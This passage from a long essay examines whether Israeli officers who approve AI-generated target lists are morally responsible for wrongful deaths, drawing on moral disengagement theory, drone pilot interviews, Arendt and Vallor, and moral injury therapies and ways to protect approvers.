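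| He hides it | The same as if he admitted it | He answers differently when nobody can identify him |
| He had no real part | He is not responsible for the death | Records show that the strike did not depend on him |

These explanations can overlap. An officer may believe a strike was right partly because nobody told him whom it killed.

Only the last explanation supports the conclusion that the approver is no longer responsible, and it covers fewer people than it may seem to. An officer had no part in a death if pilots bombed the house before the officer opened the file, or if a commander approved the strike using the officer's login. B. called himself a stamp of approval, but if the army could not bomb a house without that stamp, he did take part, even if any colleague would have stamped it too. If an approver had no part, the army's records would prove it, and his calm would add almost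 no evidence.

### Switching off self-reproach

The best-known account of how people avoid guilt comes from the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argued that people usually keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them, but can switch off this self-condemnation for particular acts. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. He later applied them to American drone strikes in *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017). Each of the eight has a counterpart when soldiers approve names from a list.

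People can change how they see the act itself by giving it a worthy purpose (moral justification), describing it in harmless words (euphemistic labelling) or comparing it with something worse (advantageous comparison). An Israeli officer could tell himself that each name he approves helps to prevent another October 7. He speaks of "targets" and "collateral damage", much as American drone staff used "baseball card" for the summary that put a suspect on a watchlist. The officer who said that the machine "did it coldly" was also comparing it with grieving soldiers, whom he trusted less.

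People can also play down their own part, either by attributing the decision to an authority (displacement of responsibility) or by spreading it over a group (diffusion of responsibility). An approver can say that his commanders set the threshold, or that an engineer, a commander and a pilot share responsibility for the death with him. He can ignore or minimise the harm, which takes no effort if nobody tells him about it. He can also deny the victim's humanity or blame the victim. A man who appears as a number between 1 and 100 already hardly seems human, and an officer may blame him for sleeping in a house full of children.

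Much of the moral disengagement has already happened when an approver sits down at his desk. Bandura similarly thinks that the military hierarchy provides much of the disengagement in drone warfare. This makes it hard to tell an approver who has disengaged from one who has only followed the procedure. It may also make the disengaged approver slightly less blameworthy, since he accepted excuses that others invented.

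Morally disengaged people can be very conscientious. Bandura distinguishes duty to superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, and thinks the best functionaries have a strong sense of duty but feel no responsibility for the harm they cause. An officer who takes pride in clearing his queue of targets accurately, but never thinks of the men in it as his concern, would fit this description.

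The closest research to divided approval concerns the death penalty. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of prison staff in three southern US states: execution teams, support teams who comfort the families of victims and condemned inmates, and guards who take no part in executions. The researchers interviewed nearly 250 people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff*. The execution teams justified executions most strongly and most readily denied personal responsibility for them.

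Execution teams divide the work so that nobody feels like the executioner. Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, an encyclopedia article, describes how one member straps down the left leg, another the right leg, and others the arms, torso and head. A guard at San Quentin prison who had strapped down offenders' legs in 126 executions said that he "never pulled the trigger".

The guards who took no part showed little moral disengagement, presumably because they had nothing to excuse. This suggests that an approver who had no real part in a death would be calm without needing excuses. A calm approver who insists that the commander or the machine decided looks more like the executioners. The two groups of staff may have differed from the start, because those who already supported the death penalty may have been readier to join the execution teams. But support staff became more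 morally disengaged as they took part in more executions, so involvement probably changes people too.

Approvers also have less to lean on than executioners, who can point to a trial, a verdict and years of appeals.

### A military objective for every strike

Many of the Israelis who carried out the bombing of Gaza seem to have believed that each strike was justified. +972 Magazine's *One target at a time*, an essay by a journalist who interviewed dozens of soldiers and officers, says few of them thought they were taking part in genocide. Intelligence officers and commanders often reasoned that they might have committed crimes but were not murderers, because every strike had a specific military objective. The essay argues that Israel did commit genocide, which Israel denies, but its account of how soldiers justified each strike is useful either way.

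One soldier described helping to shell a block of more than ten apartment buildings. She knew beforehand that about 300 civilians would probably die. Intelligence suggested that a fairly senior Hamas commander might be hiding under one of the buildings, though nobody knew which. She conceded the attack amounted to a massacre, but said the aim was to hit the commander.

She did not deny the harm or her part in it. Her reasoning resembles an old principle in the ethics of war, which treats killing civilians on purpose as worse than killing them as a side effect. But that principle, like the law, also forbids side effects that are excessive compared with the military gain. The commander's presence would show only that the army had a legitimate target, not that killing him justified the loss of 300 lives.

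The essay argues that artificial intelligence makes this kind of reasoning easier to sustain, because it produces an endless stream of apparent military justifications. A soldier who wants to attack a house normally has to find a reason, but an approver receives one along with the name, so he may never think the killing needs defending. And because he considers one target at a time, he never has to ask whether the whole campaign is justified.

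The soldiers who took part in killing 300 people to reach one man also told the journalist that the presence of a single Jewish child would probably have stopped them. This is reason to doubt that the target's importance fully explains their calm. An army may owe more to its own citizens than to other people, but it would be a strange coincidence if killing the commander justified 300 deaths but not one more. Dehumanisation explains their answer better. Researchers could ask approvers whether they would accept the same rule if the neighbours were their own people.

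### Pride, routine and late distress

Ukrainian drone pilots do a very different job from approvers, since they fire the weapons, watch the results and mostly kill enemy soldiers. Their accounts are useful here because pilots who did much the same work have described such different feelings about it. The Kyiv Independent's *You try not to look at the face*, published in November 2026, draws on interviews with six former pilots.

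Mariia, 28, called killing Russian soldiers "a joy" and compared it to scoring in a video game, though she also described her excitement as psychological protection. Yehor, a former company commander, said that his first confirmed kills with drones felt better than a birthday, and that killing later became just work. In 2022 he treated the wounds of a surrendering Russian soldier. Since then, he said, his ability to see Russians as human had fallen to zero. He also said that the sounds of his best friend dying beside him still haunt him.

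Mariia and Yehor feel no guilt, but neither suggests that somebody else did the killing. People who are proud of an act claim it as their own, so someone can feel no guilt and still accept full responsibility. A calm approver should therefore be asked whether he is proud or indifferent before anyone decides what his calm means.

Serhii, who is 26, believes he killed about 130 people and said he had never struggled psychologically with it. Yet he sometimes thinks about his home village, which has perhaps 300 to 400 people and could not replace 130 of them in ten years. An approver who signs thirty names a day would reach 130 within a week, and could make the same comparison with his own village.

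Dmytro Havinskyi, a 50-year-old father of three, is the least settled of the pilots the article describes in detail. He avoided looking at faces before he dropped explosives and tried not to count the dead. The next day, each death felt to him like a frightening film. But he said something was "still lingering" inside him, and war stories could bring the memories back. He remembers a badly wounded soldier crawling for cover when the order came to kill him. Havinskyi obeyed, told himself the man would have bled to death anyway, and wondered aloud whether he was just trying to justify it. The law protects a wounded soldier who can no longer fight, however the pilot feels about killing him, so feelings like these wouldn't help a court.

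Havinskyi had to train himself not to look at faces, but a soldier who approves targets from a list sees none. That may protect him, or it may only leave him with less to remember until someone shows him a photograph of the people killed.

Other pilots give no hint of distress. Večernji list's *Mladić koji se bori za Ukrajinu*, a Croatian article relaying reporting by The Times, quotes a 25-year-old Australian who felt nothing after his first kill and compared it to driving a toy into someone. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, an article published by Air University, warns that writers tend to portray drone crews as either traumatised heroes or trigger-happy "joystick warriors". These pilots fit neither description, and a few interviews can't show how many of them will still feel the same in ten years.

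Peter Lee, the researcher who interviewed British Reaper crews, told the Kyiv Independent that trauma can surface in drone pilots years later, even if they do not yet realise the work has affected them. Levi-Belz has described the same delay among Israeli soldiers. Neither claim rests on a study that followed the same approvers over time. Such a study would need to ask approvers about guilt soon after they leave the job and again several years later, and record what they learned in between.

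If guilt does come late, calm is a poor guide to responsibility. Suppose an officer feels nothing about a name he approved in 2023 and terrible guilt about it in 2030. What he did, what he knew and what he could have done in those 20 seconds have not changed, so his calm and his guilt cannot both be accurate. The guilt is not necessarily the accurate feeling, because hindsight can distort it.

### When feeling nothing is a fault

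Some writers think a person can be at fault precisely because he is untroubled. The best-known version of this view comes from Hannah Arendt, a German-born political philosopher who reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* she described him as a man who did not think, who spoke in stock phrases and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view.

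Arendt later described thinking as a silent conversation with oneself. Someone who has that conversation has a reason not to murder, because he would then have to live with a murderer, but someone who never starts it can do terrible things without feeling guilty. Arendt did not regard thoughtlessness as an excuse, and she supported Eichmann's death sentence.

The historian Bettina Stangneth has since used records of Eichmann's years in Argentina to argue that he was a committed Nazi who pretended in court to be a dull official. If she is right, he felt no guilt because he believed in the killing, and he is a poor example of Arendt's idea.

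An officer who approves targets in a war can fail to think, as Eichmann did, without being an Eichmann. Twenty seconds is too short to think about a name, but B. could think about the procedure in the evenings. He knew that about one name in ten was wrong, which gave him a specific problem to consider.

*Crimes of Dispassion*, by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, focuses more on the system that makes people calm. Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage or fear, which machines do not feel. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst violence in history was cold and organised. Drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, they explain that people hold back less when an authority approves the violence, when routine leaves them few decisions to make, and when they stop seeing the victims as human. In Vietnam, for example, American commanders measured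 success by the number of enemy dead, which encouraged troops to treat almost any Vietnamese person as a possible enemy.

Renic and Schwarz write about weapons that select their own targets, and they say they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide. But they describe operators who must act on a computer's output within seconds, "without really making a decision", which is close to B.'s account of his work. In discussing Kelman, they write that people who carry out violence have "lost, or abdicated" their agency. Whether agency was lost or abdicated matters a great deal for blame. An approver whose commanders gave him no time or information has a partial excuse, while one who stopped asking questions because it was easier does not, though both could feel equally calm.

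Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, offers a third reason for concern. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she argues that people learn to make good moral decisions through practice, as they learn a craft, and that soldiers could lose this ability if machines decided for them. She calls this moral deskilling. Keeping a human to approve or veto the machine's choices would not prevent it, because approving takes a much narrower set of skills than deciding. A supervisor needs experience making that kind of decision to override one well.

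Vallor had already discussed an algorithm, developed at the US Military Academy at West Point, that ranked the most valuable targets in a terrorist network, and asked what moral skills staff would need if an army relied on it. In Gaza, an older officer who had once spent days cross-checking evidence about a single militant could recognise how little a 20-second check involved. A recruit who had only ever worked from Lavender's lists might see nothing missing. He would feel no guilt because he had never learned what a proper check looked like, and the people who trained him would share the blame.

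This is a prediction, and Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people depends on how they use it. Researchers could test the prediction by giving both groups files with planted errors and comparing which errors each group notices.

All three arguments depend on the approver being responsible for something, because nobody is at fault for feeling no guilt about a death he had no part in. So an approver's thoughtlessness can make his conduct worse, but it can't prove that the decision was his.

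### When calm is proper

A soldier who has killed lawfully and carefully may have nothing to feel guilty about. Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, made a related objection to Bandura's article on drones. British Reaper crews could refuse shots that might kill civilians, and regularly did. Lee saw some crew members' distress as a sign that they were morally engaged with their work. He also thought some of the comparisons soldiers make between their own conduct and the enemy's are legitimate. One sensor operator had called Islamic State fighters the easiest enemy he would ever face, because they executed gay men and enslaved Yazidi women.

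Bandura replied in *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017) that soldiers can be morally engaged in a mission while disengaging from the killing it requires, which lets them live at peace with themselves. He classed the sensor operator's remark as dehumanizing the enemy. That seems unfair, since the operator was condemning what the fighters did.

The exchange shows a problem with using Bandura's theory to judge approvers. He counts moral justification as a form of disengagement, whether or not the justification is good. A soldier who correctly believes that he is preventing a massacre and one who wrongly believes it could give the same answers on a questionnaire, so telling them apart requires examining the strike.

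An analyst who spends five hours on a building, confirms that it is a weapons store and makes sure that nobody lives there can reasonably feel no guilt. If he still turned out to be wrong, agent-regret would be more fitting than guilt. Having turned down other targets for reasons he could explain would also count in his favour.

Calm that varies with the facts is a better sign of judgement than calm about everything. Bandura himself wrote that American drone pilots were not distraught about killing combatants when they thought it justified, but were haunted by images of dead women and children. B.'s 20-second check could not justify the calm of the careful analyst. If B. was calm, he would need a different defence, such as the view that an error rate of about 10 percent was acceptable in that war, which is a moral claim that others can dispute.

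### Which feeling is better evidence

An approver's guilt is usually stronger evidence of fault than its absence is of innocence, mainly because so many approvers who are at fault could feel no guilt. Imagine 100 officers who approve names from a list, of whom 80 are at fault to some degree. Few of them learn what happened, so suppose that 20 percent of those at fault feel guilty, along with 5 percent of the others. Then 17 officers feel guilty, of whom 16 are at fault, and 83 do not, of whom 64 are at fault. Learning that an officer feels guilty therefore raises the chance that he is at fault from 80 to 94 percent, while learning that he does not lowers it only to 77 percent.

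These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. At Minab, the staff know that children died, so even blameless people would probably feel terrible. Suppose 90 percent of those at fault feel guilty, and 60 percent of the others do. Guilt then raises the chance of fault only from 80 to 86 percent, but the absence of guilt lowers it to 50 percent. The absence of guilt is more informative when everyone knows the outcome, although an officer facing an investigation has more reason to hide his guilt.

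People also have more to gain from calm than from guilt. Guilt is painful, so few people would invent it, although some exaggerate it. Calm is comfortable for the approver and useful to an army that needs him back at his desk the next morning, so both have reasons to encourage it. A calm approver's explanation can still be worth checking. If he says his commander assured him that the software was almost never wrong, investigators can ask the commander, and the answer may clear the approver and implicate someone else.

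## Whether the guilt should be treated, prevented or left alone

An approver who believes he helped to kill innocent people may sleep badly, drink or think about suicide, whether or not he was at fault, and that is a good reason to offer him help. But some treatments reduce guilt by changing what patients believe about their own part in an event, so it matters whether those beliefs were wrong.

### How therapies handle guilt

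Cognitive therapy for PTSD is based on the idea that distress persists partly because of what the patient thinks the event means, such as "it was my fault". Thew, Warnock-Parkes and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing your delivery of cognitive therapy for PTSD*, advise therapists to have patients relive the memory in their imagination as soon as possible. Patients also test their beliefs, for example by surveying what other people think or by revisiting the place where the event happened, in person or on Google Street View. For guilt, therapists often use a pie chart. The patient lists everyone who contributed to the event, gives each a slice of the responsibility and draws his own slice last.

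An approver might give slices of the blame to the people who set Lavender's threshold, the commanders who shortened the check, the commander who approved the strike and the pilot. If he began by blaming himself for everything and ended with a tenth of it, he would probably feel better, and his judgment might be more accurate. But the slices have to add up to 100 percent, so every extra person shrinks his own. On Kutz's view, someone who intentionally joins in a killing can be accountable for all of it, however many others take part. The exercise could also teach an approver to spread responsibility until none of it seems to be his, which Bandura counts as moral disengagement.

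The work on memory may suit approvers less well, because a sensor operator can relive a strike he watched, while B. may remember only a voice and a list.

Trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy takes about six sessions. The therapist and patient discuss where the guilt comes from, try to judge the patient's role accurately, and ask what value the guilt expresses. A veteran may keep punishing himself because stopping would feel like no longer caring about the dead. In therapy, he looks for a better way to express that care, such as helping people in a similar position.

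In a trial with 145 American veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, most of whom had PTSD, trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy (TrIGR) reduced guilt, PTSD symptoms and depression more than patient-guided supportive sessions. *Changes in guilt cognitions mediate the effect of trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy* (2024) links the improvement in PTSD and depression to changes in what the veterans believed about their guilt. A questionnaire can show that a veteran blames himself less, but not whether he is right to do so. UC San Diego's *Non-Inferiority Trial of TrIGR for PTSD* compares the therapy with cognitive processing therapy, a longer and widely used treatment in which patients examine and challenge their beliefs about the trauma.

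A patient can go through adaptive disclosure without concluding that he was innocent. He describes the event in detail, holds an imaginary conversation with a moral authority who forgives him, and discusses what the event should mean for the rest of his life. An approver would have to choose this authority carefully. A commander who told him that 20 seconds was enough to check a target has his own reasons to forgive him, and nobody in the therapy session can forgive him on behalf of the families of the people killed.

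The treatment Impact of Killing is probably the closest match for approvers. Its pilot trial accepted men with PTSD who were distressed about killing someone or about being responsible for a death in a war zone, and the second group could include approvers. The therapist acknowledges that the killing may have violated the patient's morals, and works with him on forgiving himself and making amends.

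*Moral injury prevention and intervention* (Williamson, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) reviews these and other treatments. The table gives some of the results, counting only patients who received the named treatment.

| Treatment | Patients treated | Sessions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive disclosure | 62 marines and sailors | 8 | PTSD symptoms fell, much as they did with cognitive processing therapy |
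| Adaptive disclosure with compassion and mindfulness training | 89 veterans | 12 | PTSD symptoms, anger and impairment fell, but alcohol misuse did not |
| Trauma-informed guilt reduction | 74 veterans | 6–7 | PTSD symptoms, depression, shame and distress fell, but quality of life did not change |
| Impact of Killing | 17 veterans | 6–8 | PTSD symptoms and distress improved |
| Restore and Rebuild, an online British treatment | 20 veterans | 20 | PTSD symptoms, depression, alcohol misuse and distress from moral injury fell |
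| Building Spiritual Strengths, led by chaplains | 71 veterans | 8 | PTSD symptoms fell, as they did in an ordinary support group |

Some of these results are uncertain. *Moral Injury, Chaplaincy and Mental Health Provider Approaches to Treatment* reports that Impact of Killing also improved veterans' participation in community life compared with a waiting list, but Williamson and colleagues say the difference was not statistically significant. The trial had only 35 participants. Williamson and colleagues found no treatment that clearly works best, and few of the studies recorded whether a patient's distress came from something he did, something he failed to do or a betrayal.

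None of the trials in their review singles out drone crews or intelligence analysts. Some of the veterans may have done such work, but nobody reported separate results for them. In *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field*, Duque reports that American military psychologists suggest cognitive processing therapy may ease drone crews' guilt, but he cites no trial. So a therapist treating an approver has to rely on studies of people, most of whom had a very different experience of war.

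### When the guilt is accurate

Williamson and colleagues warn that therapy designed to correct mistaken beliefs may not suit people whose self-blame is justified. A therapist can fairly help an officer see that his commander misled him about the system's error rate. The same reassurance would be false for an officer who knew the rate and could have spent longer checking each name. That officer needs a treatment that lets him admit the wrong and work out what he can do about it.

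Many approvers probably need some of both. The officer who approved 200 names might blame himself for 20 errors, when a longer check would have caught only ten. But he does not know which ten, and his therapist cannot look at the files. He may also not feel free to describe the work. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* (Sixta Rinehart, 2026), an article for military chaplains about American drone crews, reports that soldiers often fear losing their security clearance if they talk about a mission. One remedy it reports is to clear a unit's support staff to hear the details of its missions. This would also help a therapist judge how much of an approver's guilt is justified. However, a military therapist works for the army that designed the approval procedure, and may find it hard to criticise that procedure.

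Approvers could also help one another. *Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury* proposes groups in which veterans discuss the details of what happened with others who have been to war. Colleagues from a target centre would understand the work and might already have clearance, but they would also share an interest in deciding that nobody was to blame.

Some philosophers object to the whole clinical approach. Molendijk, Kramer and Verweij (2018) argue in *Moral Aspects of "Moral Injury"* that current accounts treat the moral side of trauma in a mechanical and individual way, in which an event violates a soldier's moral code and symptoms follow. This makes it easy to overlook whether the soldier has judged himself correctly and whether other people should have acted differently. If a therapist treats only the guilt, the approver may recover while the army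 keeps the 20-second check.

Nancy Sherman, who wrote about Captain Prior and Sergeant Fiebrandt, also thinks that a soldier's guilt can be a reasonable moral response that deserves to be taken seriously. But she does not want soldiers to punish themselves forever, and she recommends self-empathy, which means looking back on one's own conduct with the fairness and compassion one would show a friend.

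Chaplains have religious reasons to agree with her. Alexander, the navy chaplain, calls war a moral arena and quotes the Union army's code of 1863, under which soldiers remain "moral beings, responsible to one another and to God". In many religious traditions, a guilty person should confess and make amends before he seeks relief. Yet a chaplain at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada advised colleagues not to be too theological with drone crews, and Sixta Rinehart recommends that chaplains not judge. Withholding judgement may persuade a young approver to talk, but it also makes it harder for the chaplain to tell him that he did wrong.

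Even the name of the condition can imply an answer to the question. The US Marine Corps prefers "inner conflict" to "moral injury", to avoid suggesting that a marine broke the law.

These objections do not justify leaving an approver in misery, because guilt can be accurate and still hurt far more than it helps. Some critics of autonomous weapons go further and claim that a decision to kill requires the person making it to suffer psychologically, which Heller (2023) challenges in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. It is hard to see how an approver's insomnia helps the family of a man he wrongly approved as a target. An apology, testimony or a change in the procedure might help them, and he is more likely to manage any of these if he is well. A therapist can relieve his despair without telling him that he was innocent.

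### Letting machines do the killing

Preventing moral injury would be better than treating it, and the most drastic way to prevent it is to take soldiers out of killing. Cappuccio and colleagues ask whether armies would be obliged to do this if it worked. They regard moral injury as a deterioration of character that a just society is committed to preventing. If they are right, and autonomous weapons can prevent it, armies seem to have a duty to use them. But that duty depends on whether the weapons would reduce the risk more effectively than similar solutions, and whether using them would have unethical consequences that make them unsuitable.

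Alexander writes that Cappuccio and colleagues consider replacing soldiers "ethically imperative". Their abstract seems more cautious, comparing moral injury with moral deskilling and describing "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue. Moral injury and deskilling are both forms of character deterioration, so the reason for preventing one also applies to the other, and an army would fail by that standard if it protected its soldiers from guilt by letting them lose their judgement.

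Writers disagree about what causes deskilling, and *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* questions whether it is even a suitable concept. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* attributes it to lost practice, as Vallor does. Hovd, in *Tools of war and virtue*, explains it by the structure of military institutions. Hovd's explanation fits Lavender best, because people in the army decided how short the check could be.

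The ethicist Adam Henschke, whose work Sixta Rinehart summarises, counts becoming numb to killing as a second kind of moral injury. This stretches the term, since a numb approver feels none of the distress that the usual definitions describe. But the idea is useful for judging prevention, because a low number of complaints may mean that approvers have become numb.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option violates a serious obligation, and the people who make them may carry a heavy burden afterwards. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare them that burden, and Danaher thinks this is sometimes worth the loss of responsibility.

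A commander who can stop a rocket crew only by killing the family next door faces a tragic choice. Most of B.'s decisions do not seem to have been tragic in this way, because spending ten minutes on a junior suspect, or leaving him alone for a day, would not obviously have violated a serious obligation.

Sparrow's objection to responsibility gaps also applies to tragic choices. The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that machines create such gaps, arguing that people hold one another responsible in several ways, some of which remain available when machines are involved.

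Nominal approval also fails to provide the benefit Danaher describes, which depends on the machine really taking over the choice. An army that requires an approver's signature will still treat the choice as his, so he keeps the burden Danaher wants to lift but lacks the control that would make it fair.

Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser would probably call this moral exploitation. In *Outsourcing Duty* (2022), they argue that American society takes unfair advantage of its soldiers by making them carry moral burdens that the public ought to share, including the risk of killing wrongly. Soldiers are vulnerable to this partly because many are young when they enlist. According to Sixta Rinehart, some American sensor operators are 17 when they join.

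Scharre writes, in a passage Alexander quotes, that "someone should bear the moral burden of war". It doesn't follow that this should be the most junior person in the chain. By Robillard and Strawser's argument, an approver could be exploited even if he never feels guilty, because others chose the risk of wrongdoing he carries. Therapy afterwards would not make that fair, but an army could reduce the unfairness by making whoever sets the threshold sign for the number of errors it is likely to produce.

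### Changing what approvers see

Strawser had earlier argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armies have a duty to use drones because drones protect their crews, provided the protection does not interfere with the crews' ability to act justly. The same condition is a good test for attempts to protect approvers from distress.

Devitt suggests several such protections, adapted from ways social media companies could shield their content moderators. Software could assess the damage after a strike, so that fewer people have to look at it. It could also limit how many seconds of disturbing material each person sees, or how severe that material is. Or it could divide the material among a team, so that together they witness everything but nobody sees too much, and they can talk about it. Devitt leaves each country to decide how much its operators should experience, but thinks it is negligent to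 build these systems without considering the question.

Some of this easily passes Strawser's test. For example, an analyst who has already confirmed that a strike killed a child learns nothing new from watching the footage a fifth time.

Dividing the material among analysts is riskier. Suppose the software keeps mistaking civil defence workers for militants, and this causes five wrongful deaths in 100 strikes. An analyst who reviewed all 100 might notice the pattern. If five analysts reviewed 20 strikes each, each would see about one such death and could take it for an accident. The team would need to compare what they found, as well as talk about how they feel.

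Limiting disturbing material would achieve little for an approver like B., who sees almost nothing and may need to see more. Devitt also describes ways AI could prevent the wrongful deaths themselves, based on an analysis by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. Software could warn that civilians have moved into an area, that a new image no longer matches an earlier estimate of who is there, that troops have confused one vehicle or place with another, or that a building carries a protected symbol. An approver who received such a warning in time would have a reason to refuse and less to regret later.

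Preparation could also help, because feeling unprepared for a job is a risk factor for moral injury. Williamson and colleagues recommend that teams talk openly about the moral problems they are likely to face. At Creech, crews can request presentations on the psychology of killing, which include just war theory and the reasons for strikes. But professionals with moral injury often cope by telling themselves that they acted for the greater good, and a presentation that only supplied such reasons could train approvers to stop asking whether a particular strike was right. Presentations should also explain how to recognize a bad target and whom to call about one.

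Williamson and colleagues recommend complaint procedures that protect staff from retaliation. They also warn that an organisation which claims to have learned from an event but changes nothing may betray its staff again. Approvers would also benefit from more control over the pace of their work, given the research on strain that Devitt reports. These two protections may be the most valuable, because they make it easier to stop a strike as well as to live with the job.

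### Whether distress stops bad strikes

Williamson and colleagues regard moral distress as a natural reaction that can prompt people to do the right thing, such as speaking up for a mistreated patient. If so, sparing approvers this distress might also lead them to refuse fewer targets.

The evidence from drone crews is mixed. Jake and another British crew member became unable to kill even legal targets, so their distress did not help them tell good strikes from bad ones. Nir, the Israeli drone operator, kept serving long after the ambush in Rafah. Distress also often comes too late. An officer who first feels guilty when he holds his newborn child cannot withdraw an approval he gave three years earlier, though he can refuse to return to the job.

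Distress also doesn't help a soldier who can't tell which men were marked by mistake, since rejecting names at random saves few of them. A line in the file saying that a man drives an ambulance could save him without distressing anyone.

Distress may matter more before the decision than after it, because it gives an approver a reason to open the file. An officer who dreads killing a civilian will check more carefully than one who has learned not to care, provided he has time and the file contains something to find. Protecting him from that dread would be a mistake, even if it helped him sleep.

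Researchers could test how much distress approvers need to feel to refuse wrongful strikes by giving them simulated target lists with planted errors. One group would see a name and a score. Another would also read that three children live in the house, and a third would see the children's photographs. If the written facts led to as many justified refusals as the photographs, and caused less distress, armies could stop showing approvers the photographs without putting more civilians at risk. If people refused only when they saw the children's faces, removing the photographs would lead to more civilian deaths.
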